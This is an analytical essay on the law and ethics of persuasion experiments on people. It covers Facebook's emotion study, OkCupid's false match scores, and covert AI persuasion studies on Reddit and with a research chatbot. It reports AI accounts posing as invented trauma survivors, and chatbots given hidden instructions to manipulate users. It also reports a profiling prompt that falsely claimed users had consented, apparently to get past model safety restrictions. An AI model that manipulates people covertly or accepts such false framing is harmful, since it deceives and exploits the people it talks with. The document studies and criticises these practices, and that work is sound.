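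In 2001, a federal bioethics commission wrote that an unknown amount of research without federal funding was "completely unregulated under the federal system", a statement the Maryland Attorney General quotes. This gap became widely known in 2014, when Facebook published an experiment on its users' emotions. The Food and Drug Administration has its own rules for privately funded trials of drugs and medical devices, but an ordinary chatbot that argues about school hours is not a drug or a device.

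Collaboration can bring a study back under review. A university may require its staff to get approval for research whoever funds it, so a lab that works with a professor may need the approval of the university's review board. It is less clear whether joint work with a government body is covered. If a federal institute lends staff or computing power to a lab's persuasion test without giving it a grant, the institute might still be "supporting" the research. Under the regulation, the head of the agency makes the final judgement about coverage.

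### Maryland's wider rule

The Common Rule lets states add protections, and Maryland has done so since October 2002. Its statute requires anyone conducting research on a human subject to follow the federal regulations, and it applies to "all research using a human subject", regardless of the federal limits on which research is covered (FindLaw, *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*, 2025). A company that runs a persuasion study in Baltimore therefore has to follow the Common Rule even if it has never received government funding.

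The statute does not require board review of every study. The Attorney General concluded in 2002 that researchers in Maryland can still use the federal exemptions. The legal definition also covers later revisions of the federal regulations, according to Counsel Stack's *Md. Code Ann., Health* (2026), so the exemption for benign interventions should be available too. A lab could use it for a short, mild study whose participants had agreed to some deception.

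Maryland's statute has two features that the federal system lacks for private research. The state's Attorney General can ask a court to stop an unlawful study, and anyone may request a review board's minutes, though the board may first remove confidential material. An outsider might learn more from those minutes about how reviewers judged a lab's persuasion experiment than from anything the lab chose to publish.

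It is uncertain whether Maryland's statute covers a San Francisco lab that recruits online. The Attorney General's office describes the law as covering research conducted in Maryland, but an online study happens in more than one place. Chen and colleagues recruited 19,145 participants for their comparison with campaign adverts. A US sample of that size would include about 350 Marylanders if it matched the national population. The state could argue that the intervention takes place where the participant reads the chatbot's messages. The lab could answer that it designed, ran and analysed the study in California, and that one state should not set the rules for research across the country. The state's argument seems reasonable if a study deliberately recruits in Maryland, but weaker if it reaches a few residents by chance. No court is known to have decided this question for an AI company.

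### Consumer law, data protection and private conditions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive commercial practices whether or not the company calls them research. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

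An A/B test in which a chatbot invents a deadline to keep subscribers paying would be a fairly easy case for the FTC, because the users lose money. A test that shifts users' opinions about the minimum wage would be much harder, since the FTC does not ordinarily treat emotional or other subjective harm as enough to make a practice unfair. Paid participants may also not count as the company's consumers. The agency could more easily act against a company that publicly promised independent review of its experiments and then skipped it. None of this has been tested on a persuasion study, and the FTC has no procedure for approving a study in advance.

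European data-protection law applies to research as well as to products. It gives extra protection to information about political opinions, which many persuasion studies collect, and generally requires a company to tell people why it is using their data. A lab that hides a study's purpose therefore has to work out how much it can lawfully withhold. If it keeps no information that could identify anyone, most of these duties no longer apply, even though the study may have affected participants just as much.

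Many psychology and medical journals also ask authors for a statement about ethics approval, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks about review board approval or an equivalent. But editors see a study only after it is over, and a lab can avoid them by publishing on its own website, as Anthropic did with its 2024 persuasion study. Recruitment platforms such as Prolific, which connect researchers with paid participants, can intervene earlier by suspending researchers who break their terms on matters such as pay and personal data. Suspension is a serious threat to a university team with one account, but less so to a company that can recruit from its own users.

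### Europe bans manipulative systems but spares research

The EU's AI Act contains a direct ban on manipulation by AI, in Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
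2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. The Commission's example is a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data.

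The school study would meet the second condition because the chatbot lies about a vote, and it might also meet the third. It would almost certainly fail the fourth, because nobody suffers significant harm by supporting a shorter school week. Most published persuasion experiments would probably fail the fourth condition too, so the ban would seldom apply to them even if the Act had no exception for research.

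The EU AI Act has two exceptions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The European Commission says that developers may experiment before release with techniques that could count as manipulative in a consumer product. It also says that research on how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli from AI is permitted.

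These exceptions fit a laboratory study of an unreleased model well. They fit less well when a lab gives hidden instructions to a model already on sale, as many persuasion studies do, because that model is past pre-release development and its maker did not build it solely for research. The lab could argue that the model and its instructions together form a new system that exists only for the study. That argument is plausible, but the Commission's examples do not address it, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding answer.

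The case for applying either exception to an A/B test on the users of a released chatbot is much weaker. Article 2(8) also does not exempt tests of unreleased systems in real-world conditions. The Act has a special procedure for some of these tests, which requires participants' free and informed consent. A company therefore cannot avoid the ban just by calling a public trial a test, although the trial would break the ban only if significant harm was likely.

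The Commission adds that even excluded research should follow recognised ethical and professional standards, but it does not tell companies to use a review board, and its guidelines are not binding. The Act therefore permits a good deal of manipulation research without making anyone responsible for checking how a lab treats its participants.

### What the state AI laws leave out

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, but none of these laws sets rules for experiments on people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as built on the same core regulatory template. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises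 the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The laws are mainly about catastrophic risk. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human supervision. The list does not include persuasion. The closest item is theft by false pretence, so a model that committed fraud on that scale on its own could qualify. A study that left one participant badly distressed would fall far below these thresholds.

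The definition of deployment also excludes most persuasion studies. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, but under SB 53, giving others access primarily to develop or evaluate a model does not count as deploying it. A lab could therefore reasonably argue that letting 200 paid participants talk to an unreleased chatbot requires no report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* extends the exception to research. The laws treat a model's deception as a reportable safety incident only when the model deceives its developer to get around controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially raises catastrophic risk.

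These laws could still affect persuasion research through the labs' own promises. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, though participants cannot sue under the act. Illinois will also require annual independent compliance audits from 2028. If a lab's framework promised that an outside board would review every manipulation study, a regulator or auditor might be able to hold the lab to that promise. But the laws define a framework as protocols for catastrophic risk, so the lab could argue that a promise about the welfare of study participants was not part of its framework.

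## What did the Facebook and OkCupid experiments settle about consent?

In the summer of 2014, the public learned that two large websites had run psychology experiments without users' knowledge. Facebook had changed the emotional tone of what people read, and the dating site OkCupid had given some users false information about how well they matched. US federal research rules did not require either company to get consent, so lawyers, bioethicists and the two companies argued in public over whether users should have been asked first. The debate changed no federal law, but it produced a serious defence of testing people without their consent, which an AI company could now use to justify experiments on chatbot users.

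### One week in the News Feed

Facebook's News Feed shows users their friends' posts when they open the site. Friends write more than most people can read, so an algorithm chooses what to show. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) used this selection to test whether moods spread between people who only read each other's posts. For one week in January 2012, Facebook filtered the feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English.

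Software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. One experiment hid some of the positive posts, and a parallel one hid some of the negative posts. In any given viewing, a post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID number. Hidden posts stayed on the page of the friend who wrote them and could appear in a later viewing. The filter did not affect private messages.

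Each experiment needed its own control group because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% a negative one. Hiding positive posts removed about twice as many posts as hiding negative ones. Facebook dropped a similar proportion of posts at random from each control group's feeds to isolate the effect of emotion.

The researchers then counted emotional words in the participants' own updates. When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. These effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations, and psychologists often call 0.2 a small effect. People also wrote slightly less, with 3.3% fewer words when positive posts were hidden.

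Kramer and colleagues argued that even tiny effects matter on a site of Facebook's size. They estimated that an effect size of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013, and they suggested that the findings were important for public health. If that argument is right, it is hard to claim that the experiment was too trivial to need consent.

The word counts measure what people wrote, which may differ from what they felt. Someone might tone down a cheerful update because friends seem gloomy, without feeling any worse. A tiny average effect also does not rule out a larger effect on a few people, such as users who were already depressed. Facebook chose participants at random without screening out vulnerable people, and later acknowledged that the sample may have included minors.

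### How Cornell's board came to leave the study alone

Kramer worked for Facebook, but Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Guillory was his graduate student at the time. Cornell had promised the government that it would apply the Common Rule to all its research on people, whoever paid for it. Its review board nevertheless concluded that it had nothing to review. According to the university's statement, reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had seen only results, not the data, so the board decided that he was not directly engaged in research on people.

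That reasoning depends on who dealt with the users and their data. According to the published paper, all three authors designed the research, but only Kramer carried it out and analysed the data. A board that asks only who handled the participants will overlook a professor who helped decide what would happen to them.

The researchers told PNAS, which published the study, that Cornell's board had placed the project outside its programme because Facebook ran the experiment "for internal purposes". But Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, recalled a letter in which they said Cornell had approved the work as a "pre-existing dataset", according to comments carried by Retraction Watch. Approval would mean that a board had looked at the project, but under the actual decision nobody at Cornell had judged its risks. Fiske also believed that Facebook had reviewed the study in some unspecified way. A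 former Facebook data scientist later wrote that no board at the company had examined experiments run for internal purposes.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor who became one of the study's main critics, calls this route around review "IRB laundering" in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (2015). A regulated institution passes enough of the work to an unregulated one to avoid both review and informed consent. Grimmelmann considered stopping this the most urgent task. Persuasion research on AI could avoid review in the same way. A professor could help write a chatbot's hidden instructions, let a company run the conversations, and receive only a table of results.

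In July 2014 PNAS published an expression of concern, a formal warning short of retraction, about the Facebook paper. Verma, the editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that informed consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most cases under the Common Rule, and that the journal's own policy was to follow the rule. He added that Facebook had no obligation to follow it, and that it did not prevent the researchers from using the data. He still considered it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with the principles of consent and opting out. Because PNAS did not retract the paper, other researchers learned that they could publish such work if a company collected the data, though perhaps with some damage to their reputation.

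### OkCupid's false match scores

On 28 July 2014, with Facebook still under criticism, OkCupid's co-founder Christian Rudder published *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014), which describes three of the dating site's own experiments. In one, OkCupid removed every photo from the site for seven hours on a day in January 2013. In another, it hid the written part of some profiles and concluded that the text accounted for less than 10% of what people thought of each other.

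In the third test, OkCupid lied to users about their match percentage, a score it calculates for each pair. The company worried that good matches got on well only because the site had told them they would, so it told pairs with a true score of 30% that their score was 90%. These users sent more first messages than they otherwise would have, and were more likely to exchange four messages, which OkCupid counted as a real conversation. The company also told well-matched pairs that they were badly matched. Conversations went best when a pair was well matched and knew it, but Rudder concluded that merely believing in a match worked as well as having one.

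Rudder defended the tests by saying that they are how websites work, and that anyone who uses the internet is the subject of hundreds of experiments at any given time. He argued that nobody has a blueprint for a dating site, most ideas are bad, and experiments show which ones to keep. This is a reasonable defence of the first two tests but a weaker one of the third. A reader with experience of psychology experiments argued in a comment on the post that hiding a profile's text changes the product, while displaying 90% for a 30% match is just lying to people.

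OkCupid corrected its lie, but Facebook did nothing similar for the people whose feeds it had altered. According to Rudder's post, OkCupid told users the true percentage after the experiment ended. In a later interview, Zwillich and Rudder's *It's Not OK Cupid*, Rudder said that every user who sent a message under a false score had received a correction. If only those users received one, the corrections missed some of the people with the most reason to complain. Someone who saw a falsely low score and therefore never wrote may have lost a possible partner without hearing about the test.

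### Why accepting the terms is not consent

Kramer and colleagues addressed consent in one sentence of their paper. They said that the work was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, which all users accept when they open an account, and that this constituted informed consent. *Emotional Contagion*, from the textbook *Bit by Bit*, identifies this basis for consent and the lack of meaningful outside review as the two main complaints about the study.

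Facebook's policy in January 2012 did not contain the word "research". It described how Facebook might use the information it received about people, such as to measure how well adverts worked or to suggest friends. It did not mention altering what people read to see how they reacted. Facebook therefore had, at most, permission to analyse people's posts, but not to try to change their moods.

Even a policy that mentioned research would have fallen well short of the usual standard for informed consent, because a general mention does not tell people what a particular study is for, what its risks are or whom to ask about it. Facebook's users also could not refuse an experiment they had never heard of, and the only sure way to avoid all such experiments was to leave the site. In *Clicking ‘Accept’ Is Not Informed Consent*, the bioethicist Craig Klugman raised the same objection to later platform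 experiments. He argued that companies could voluntarily follow research standards that are more than fifty years old, and that since they have chosen not to, people must either stop using the products or get governments to require oversight.

Grimmelmann compared the companies with universities, where academics doing similar experiments would typically need both informed consent and a board's approval. The comparison is a strong argument for review but a somewhat weaker one for consent, because a board can sometimes waive consent. A board might have waived it for the Facebook study, perhaps if the researchers had excluded minors and added a debriefing. It would have had more trouble justifying a waiver for OkCupid, whose users relied on the match score to decide whom to meet. A waiver also requires someone other than the researchers to decide whether it is justified, and nobody at either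 company is known to have done this.

Grimmelmann argued that both experiments were illegal under Maryland's statute, which extends the federal rules to privately funded research. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* objected that enforcing the statute this way would put companies in many industries at risk of breaking the law whenever they tried a basic change. That risk seems smaller if Maryland applies the federal definition of research, which excludes most tests of a button's colour but clearly covers a study written up for a scientific journal.

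### The case for testing without asking

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and lawyer, thought the critics had misjudged what Facebook and OkCupid did. Companies change their products all the time without knowing how the changes will affect people, and nobody asks them to get consent. In *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*, an opinion piece written with the psychologist Christopher Chabris, Meyer observed that Facebook began as a new way to share emotional information, with unknown effects on people's moods. OkCupid matched people for dates with an algorithm before anyone knew whether it worked.

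Suppose a company may give version A of a product to all its users, or version B to all of them. If it instead gives half of them A and half B, each person gets something the company could have given them anyway. They have no less say than they would have had without the test, because the company would not have asked for their consent to either version. The company also learns which version is better for its users and can then keep that one. In the law review article *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), Meyer calls the common failure to see this the "A/B illusion", meaning that people tend to notice the risks and the imbalance of power in a test but ignore them when a company simply imposes A.

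By the same argument, if people protest only when a company runs a controlled test, the company has an incentive to change its product for everyone on a hunch, or to test in secret. Users would then face the same risks without finding out how the change had affected them.

Facebook's experiment fits the argument less clearly. Facebook already filtered the feed, so users had no right to see any particular post. But the company would hardly have given everyone a feed with up to 90% of the cheerful posts missing. Defenders can reply that the experiment might have shown that such a feed was good for people, since some researchers believed at the time that reading about friends' happiness makes people feel worse. On that view, Facebook did not know which feed was better for users, and the ordinary one was just as untested.

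### Do people object to the experiment or to what is in it?

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, tested whether the A/B illusion is real. Across 16 studies, 5,873 participants read about a decision and rated how appropriate it was from 1 to 5. In the first study, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director prints it on every doctor's badge, some that the director hangs it as a poster in every treatment room, and others that the director randomly assigns patients to one method or the other to see which works better. The badge averaged 3.93 and the poster 4.35, but the experiment averaged only 2.74.

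The researchers found a similar pattern in scenarios about genetic testing, self-driving cars and fighting poverty, though not in one about basic income. They also found it among healthcare workers, who might be expected to value experiments. In four of the studies, they coded participants' written reasons. Among those who had read about an experiment, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who had read about a single policy made the same complaint, although that policy was also imposed without consent.

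Some objections to an experiment may be objections to one of the options it tests. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, gave the example of a dessert containing either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts, 60% will object to a random choice between the two, even if none of them dislikes experiments. In the retirement plan scenario, 19.4% of participants objected to each of the two plans, and 36.8% objected to the experiment. If mostly different people disliked each plan, their objections to the plans could account for almost all of the objections to the experiment.

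Each person in the original studies had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated how the same person would have rated both policies. They asked 99 new participants to rate the pairs, and used the correlation between those ratings to reanalyse the original data. In seven of the nine scenarios, people rated the experiment no lower than the policy they liked less, with averages of 3.48 and 3.44. They thought the other two scenarios, about the hospital checklist and a doctor testing blood pressure drugs, had other problems. For example, only the experiment showed the director withholding a safety measure that was already available. Meyer and colleagues rejected the claim that their analysis needed correcting.

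Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) answered this in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* by having the same people judge both policies and the experiment comparing them. Many people objected to an experiment even though they approved of both policies. So the illusion seems to be real, though probably less common than the 2019 averages suggest.

These surveys cannot establish whether consent is morally necessary. A person who demands consent for a test but not for a new policy is inconsistent, but could become consistent by demanding it for both. Meyer and colleagues accept that it is often perfectly reasonable to insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy. Their conclusion is narrower than Rudder's, covering only tests in which neither option is objectionable or clearly better than the other. Dietvorst and colleagues think the Facebook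 and OkCupid experiments fell outside this group because people objected to something the companies did, such as lying about a match. This seems right for OkCupid, but for Facebook it depends on how objectionable a gloomier feed is.

### Does the defence cover a chatbot told to manipulate?

An AI company could reasonably use Meyer's argument to defend some tests on its customers. Suppose it gives half of them a warmer version of its chatbot and the rest a plainer one, then measures which version persuades more people to exercise regularly. The company could fairly have released either version to everyone, and it does not know which is better for them.

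The argument fails if the company instructs one version of the chatbot to use guilt and invented deadlines. The company could not fairly give everyone that version, and it knows in advance which version treats users worse, because it wrote the instructions for that purpose. Meyer's own standard leads to the same conclusion. In *Facebook Announces New Research Policies*, an early response to the Facebook affair, Meyer (2014) argued that reviewers should look at the extra risk a study imposes on users, whatever kind of study it is. Without the experiment, these customers would have talked to the ordinary chatbot, so all the manipulation the instructions produce counts as extra risk.

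| Test | What some users get | Could the company fairly give it to everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2012 | A feed with many positive or negative posts missing | Debatable |
| OkCupid, hidden profile text | Photos without the written profile | Yes |
| OkCupid, false scores | A displayed match of 90% when the true figure is 30% | No |
| Chatbot in two styles | A warmer or a plainer manner | Yes, unless one is known to do harm |
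| Chatbot told to manipulate | Guilt and false deadlines | No |

Meyer's defence requires both options in an experiment to be acceptable, and a company's intention to impose one of them does not make it acceptable. Suppose a company planned to release a manipulative chatbot that pleads with every customer who tries to cancel. It might argue that testing the chatbot on only half of them spares the other half. If that were enough to justify the test, companies with the worst products would have the most freedom to experiment.

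Models that manipulate without instructions to do so are a harder case. The Google DeepMind model that Akbulut and colleagues tested sometimes did so when it had only a hidden goal. A chatbot on the market may occasionally do the same, and a company that counts how often this happens in ordinary conversations adds no risk for the people in them. The company can also compare two candidate versions as long as it has no idea which is more manipulative. Once the results show that one clearly is, continuing the test means knowingly giving some users the worse product, and Meyer's argument no longer justifies the test.

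The company can still argue that the knowledge is worth having. OkCupid could not have separated the effect of its algorithm from the power of suggestion without misstating some scores, and a lab may be unable to measure a manipulative tactic without using it on someone. This argument differs from the claim that the test exposes people to nothing new, because the company admits that the test burdens participants and asks others to accept that burden for the sake of the result. Review boards exist to judge that kind of trade.

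The likely effects are also larger than in 2012, because AI models now change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do. So an AI company can't rely on tiny effect sizes for reassurance, as Facebook's defenders did.

### The review process that Facebook built

In October 2014 Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, admitted that the company should have considered non-experimental methods, that a wider and more senior group should have reviewed the study, and that the company had failed to explain why and how it did the work (quoted in Fortune's *Facebook changing research methods after controversial mood study*, 2014). He did not list the lack of consent among these mistakes. Facebook promised closer review of research on particular groups or on deeply personal matters such as emotions, and set up a panel of employees from different parts of the company.

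Meyer welcomed the promise to keep publishing research but thought it impossible to judge the panel without knowing who sat on it and when it could waive consent. Meyer pointed out that review boards sometimes approve bad studies and sometimes block good ones, and that Facebook's researchers might need a way to appeal. The talk of non-experimental methods alarmed Meyer most, because these methods are often worse at showing what causes what and are not always safer for users.

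In 2016, two Facebook employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, described the process in more detail in a law review article. *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) is a shorter account for the public. Every employee who does research first attends a training course on the review programme. The employee must propose each project, before starting it, to a research lead, who is an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead can quickly approve routine work, such as testing the size of a button.

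The research lead sends a proposal to an extended review group if it focuses on a particular population, such as people of a certain age, or on a topic that people may consider deeply personal. Leads may also refer any other proposal, and Jackman says the company would rather refer too many than too few. The group's five members have experience in research, ethics, law and policy. They weigh the possible benefits to users and to general knowledge against risks such as privacy problems or effects on vulnerable people, and can ask outside experts for advice. Research starts only when all five agree that the benefits are clear and that the possible harms have been addressed.

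In one respect this is stricter than the Common Rule, which lets a majority of a board's members approve a study. But the Future of Privacy Forum's summary of the law review article describes all five members as employees, so the group lacked the outside member the rule requires. Jackman's account doesn't mention informed consent or debriefing, so a project could apparently pass the whole process without anyone asking whether its participants should know about it.

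Outsiders could see very little of how the review process worked. According to Benton's *Facebook Offers Details on How It Handles Research* (2016), Facebook declined to name the five members of the review group, and managers had discretion over which studies got a full review. Jackman gave no figures for how many proposals the group had received, changed or refused, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it was demanding or approved everything.

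The manager's first decision matters most, because the group can't protect people in a study it never sees. A proposal to hide cheerful posts and see whether people become sadder would clearly concern emotions. But Kramer and colleagues also described their experiment as one of Facebook's regular tests of what users find engaging, in this case whether emotional posts are more engaging than others. A research lead who read that description might well have treated the proposal as routine.

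## Can persuasion be tested on people who do not know it is happening?

Two research teams thought surveys were a poor guide to how AI persuades people in ordinary life, and ran field experiments instead. One team posted AI-written arguments on Reddit without asking users to take part, and told nobody until the experiment was over. The other team had 3,160 people agree to use a research chatbot, which then argued with some of them for eight weeks without telling them it was doing so.

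### Hidden AI on a debating forum

The Reddit forum r/changemyview, on which OpenAI based its ChangeMyView test, had almost four million members and is moderated by volunteers. People who post an opinion there can award a "delta", a public mark of credit, to a reply that changes their mind. The forum's rules ban undisclosed AI-generated comments.

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich broke that rule to test whether AI could change people's minds there. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's anonymous draft, describes the method. The researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. For the generic kind, the AI models saw only the post. For the personalised kind, another model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. For the third kind, the researchers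 used a version of GPT-4o trained on replies that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, a model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and one of the team's accounts posted the winner after a delay of about 15 minutes.

The team used 34 accounts, and Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them, hiding their comments without notice, according to Ho (2025) in the Washington Post. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas.

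Some accounts used invented life stories to support their case. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, in a discussion of sexual violence against men. Others posed as a Black man criticising the Black Lives Matter movement and as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* quotes the prompt, in which the researchers told the model not to lie about facts but allowed it to make up a persona. That distinction is unsound, because a claim to have survived rape is a statement of fact, and it influences readers because they believe it.

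The draft reports that 18% of the personalised replies earned a delta, compared with 17% of the generic ones, 9% of those from the specially trained model, and 3% of human replies. The personalised replies did better than 99% of the forum's regular users. These figures are less reliable than they look. The team analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts it replied to. It dropped every post that had since disappeared from the forum, and those that remained may not be typical. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, add that some of the users who seemed to change their minds may have been bots. A delta is also only a public gesture, and nobody checked whether the posters still held their new opinions a week later.

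The difference between the personalised and generic replies was well within the margin of error, so guessing strangers' ethnicity and politics, the most intrusive part of the experiment, produced no detectable gain.

### A committee that could only advise

The study went to the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee reviewed a project of four studies on reducing polarisation, only one of which would put chatbots in online forums. The university later told 404 Media, for *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the committee had considered that study "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible,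 and comply fully with the platform's rules.

The researchers broke the forum's rules and told participants nothing until the end. They could do this because the committee's assessments are recommendations without legal force. A review board under the Common Rule could have refused the study. Yet the team's draft states that the ethics committee approved the study, and the team gave the forum's moderators an approval number. The committee had asked for changes that the researchers did not make, but a reader of the draft would assume that the committee had found the experiment acceptable.

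The experiment also changed after the committee saw it. The moderators' public statement, CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), says that the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments and specially trained models without consulting the committee again. The researchers had told the moderators about a provision for group applications, which lets a team apply before it has fully defined each study. The moderators reasonably saw a high risk of abuse in this provision, since a committee can't weigh the privacy risks of profiling if the plan it reads doesn't mention profiling.

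In the profiling prompt, which 404 Media published, the researchers told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy because users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". No user had consented. Alpert and Adams interpret the claim as a way around the models' safety restrictions, and it has no other obvious purpose, though the models might have complied without it. A committee that asked to see the prompts would have found the false statement.

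The researchers' main safeguard was to read every comment. But their analysis plan, which Munger quotes in *do not worry about ethical implications*, allowed them to do this "before or shortly after" posting, which meant that a recipient might read a comment before they had checked it. They evidently also approved the comment from the supposed rape survivor, so they can't have counted invented trauma as harmful.

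### The defence and the complaint

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the importance of the subject justified it. They called the setting ethical because people on r/changemyview ask for arguments against their own views. According to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), they also believed that "an unaware setting was necessary" because people who use AI to manipulate others will not announce it. In their draft, they add that paid participants know they are being observed, which may bias the results.

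The argument about the setting has some force. Someone who posts on the forum has agreed to hear opposing arguments, and most of the topics, such as whether pit bulls are dangerous, were ordinary. But members had agreed to hear those arguments from other people, not to let a machine search their old comments for their age and ethnicity or to weigh testimony from an invented rape survivor.

The moderators made their complaint public on 26 April 2025. They called the forum "a decidedly human space" and said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They thought the study taught nothing new and pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. One moderator told Retraction Watch (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025) that the forum had helped with many earlier studies, but that these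 researchers had crossed a line by manipulating members instead of observing them.

Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado, who studies ethics and online communities, told The Atlantic that Facebook's study of emotions was much less serious by comparison. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a cantonal research ethics commission in Switzerland, objected to the deception and also told Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* that the researchers had deliberately broken the rules on which a community builds its trust.

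### How the case ended

The team contacted the moderators in March 2025 and asked to debrief the forum's members. The moderators first complained to the university and waited for its answer, so most members heard nothing for more than a month. When the moderators told them, the announcement listed only the 13 accounts that were still active. Anyone who had argued with an account that Reddit had removed had little chance of finding out that it was part of the experiment.

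The ethics committee's chair replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that the committee would review studies more strictly in future, including by coordinating with online communities beforehand. But the university opposed suppressing the results, because it considered the insights important and the risks "minimal". The researchers decided not to publish only after the case became public and Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", banned all the accounts and announced formal legal demands. They also issued what they called a "full and deeply felt apology". One of them told a colleague that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

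The university also denied responsibility, telling Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment started, and that no Zurich researchers or students were working on it at the time. Cornell's board had declined to review Facebook's study because a company ran it. In Zurich, a committee reviewed the project, but the lead researcher then left and carried it out elsewhere while still citing the committee's approval. The canton's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal inquiry, and first had to establish whether to investigate the university or the individuals.

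The university promised a detailed investigation of the case and of its own review process. It does not appear to have published the outcome.

### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion on people who had agreed to join a study. They built a chatbot with web search, voice conversations and other features of commercial products, then emailed invitations to almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For four weeks, the people who signed up did small paid tasks, such as planning trips, to get used to the chatbot.

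The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version of the chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. The other 1,738 used the same chatbot without those instructions. At the end, 632 of those 1,738 also had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view of UBI. Everyone could earn $4 a week by having at least ten conversations.

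Under its secret instructions, the chatbot could raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when it was relevant, such as when someone asked about jobs or taxes.

The covert arguments moved people's answers by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely answers vary from person to person. One open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21, though the 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

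Part of the explanation is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up UBI. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested questions about money, but 40% of the covert group still never saw UBI mentioned. Even among people who did hear the chatbot argue its assigned side, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark probably persuades less than a sustained argument, and the sentences about UBI came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

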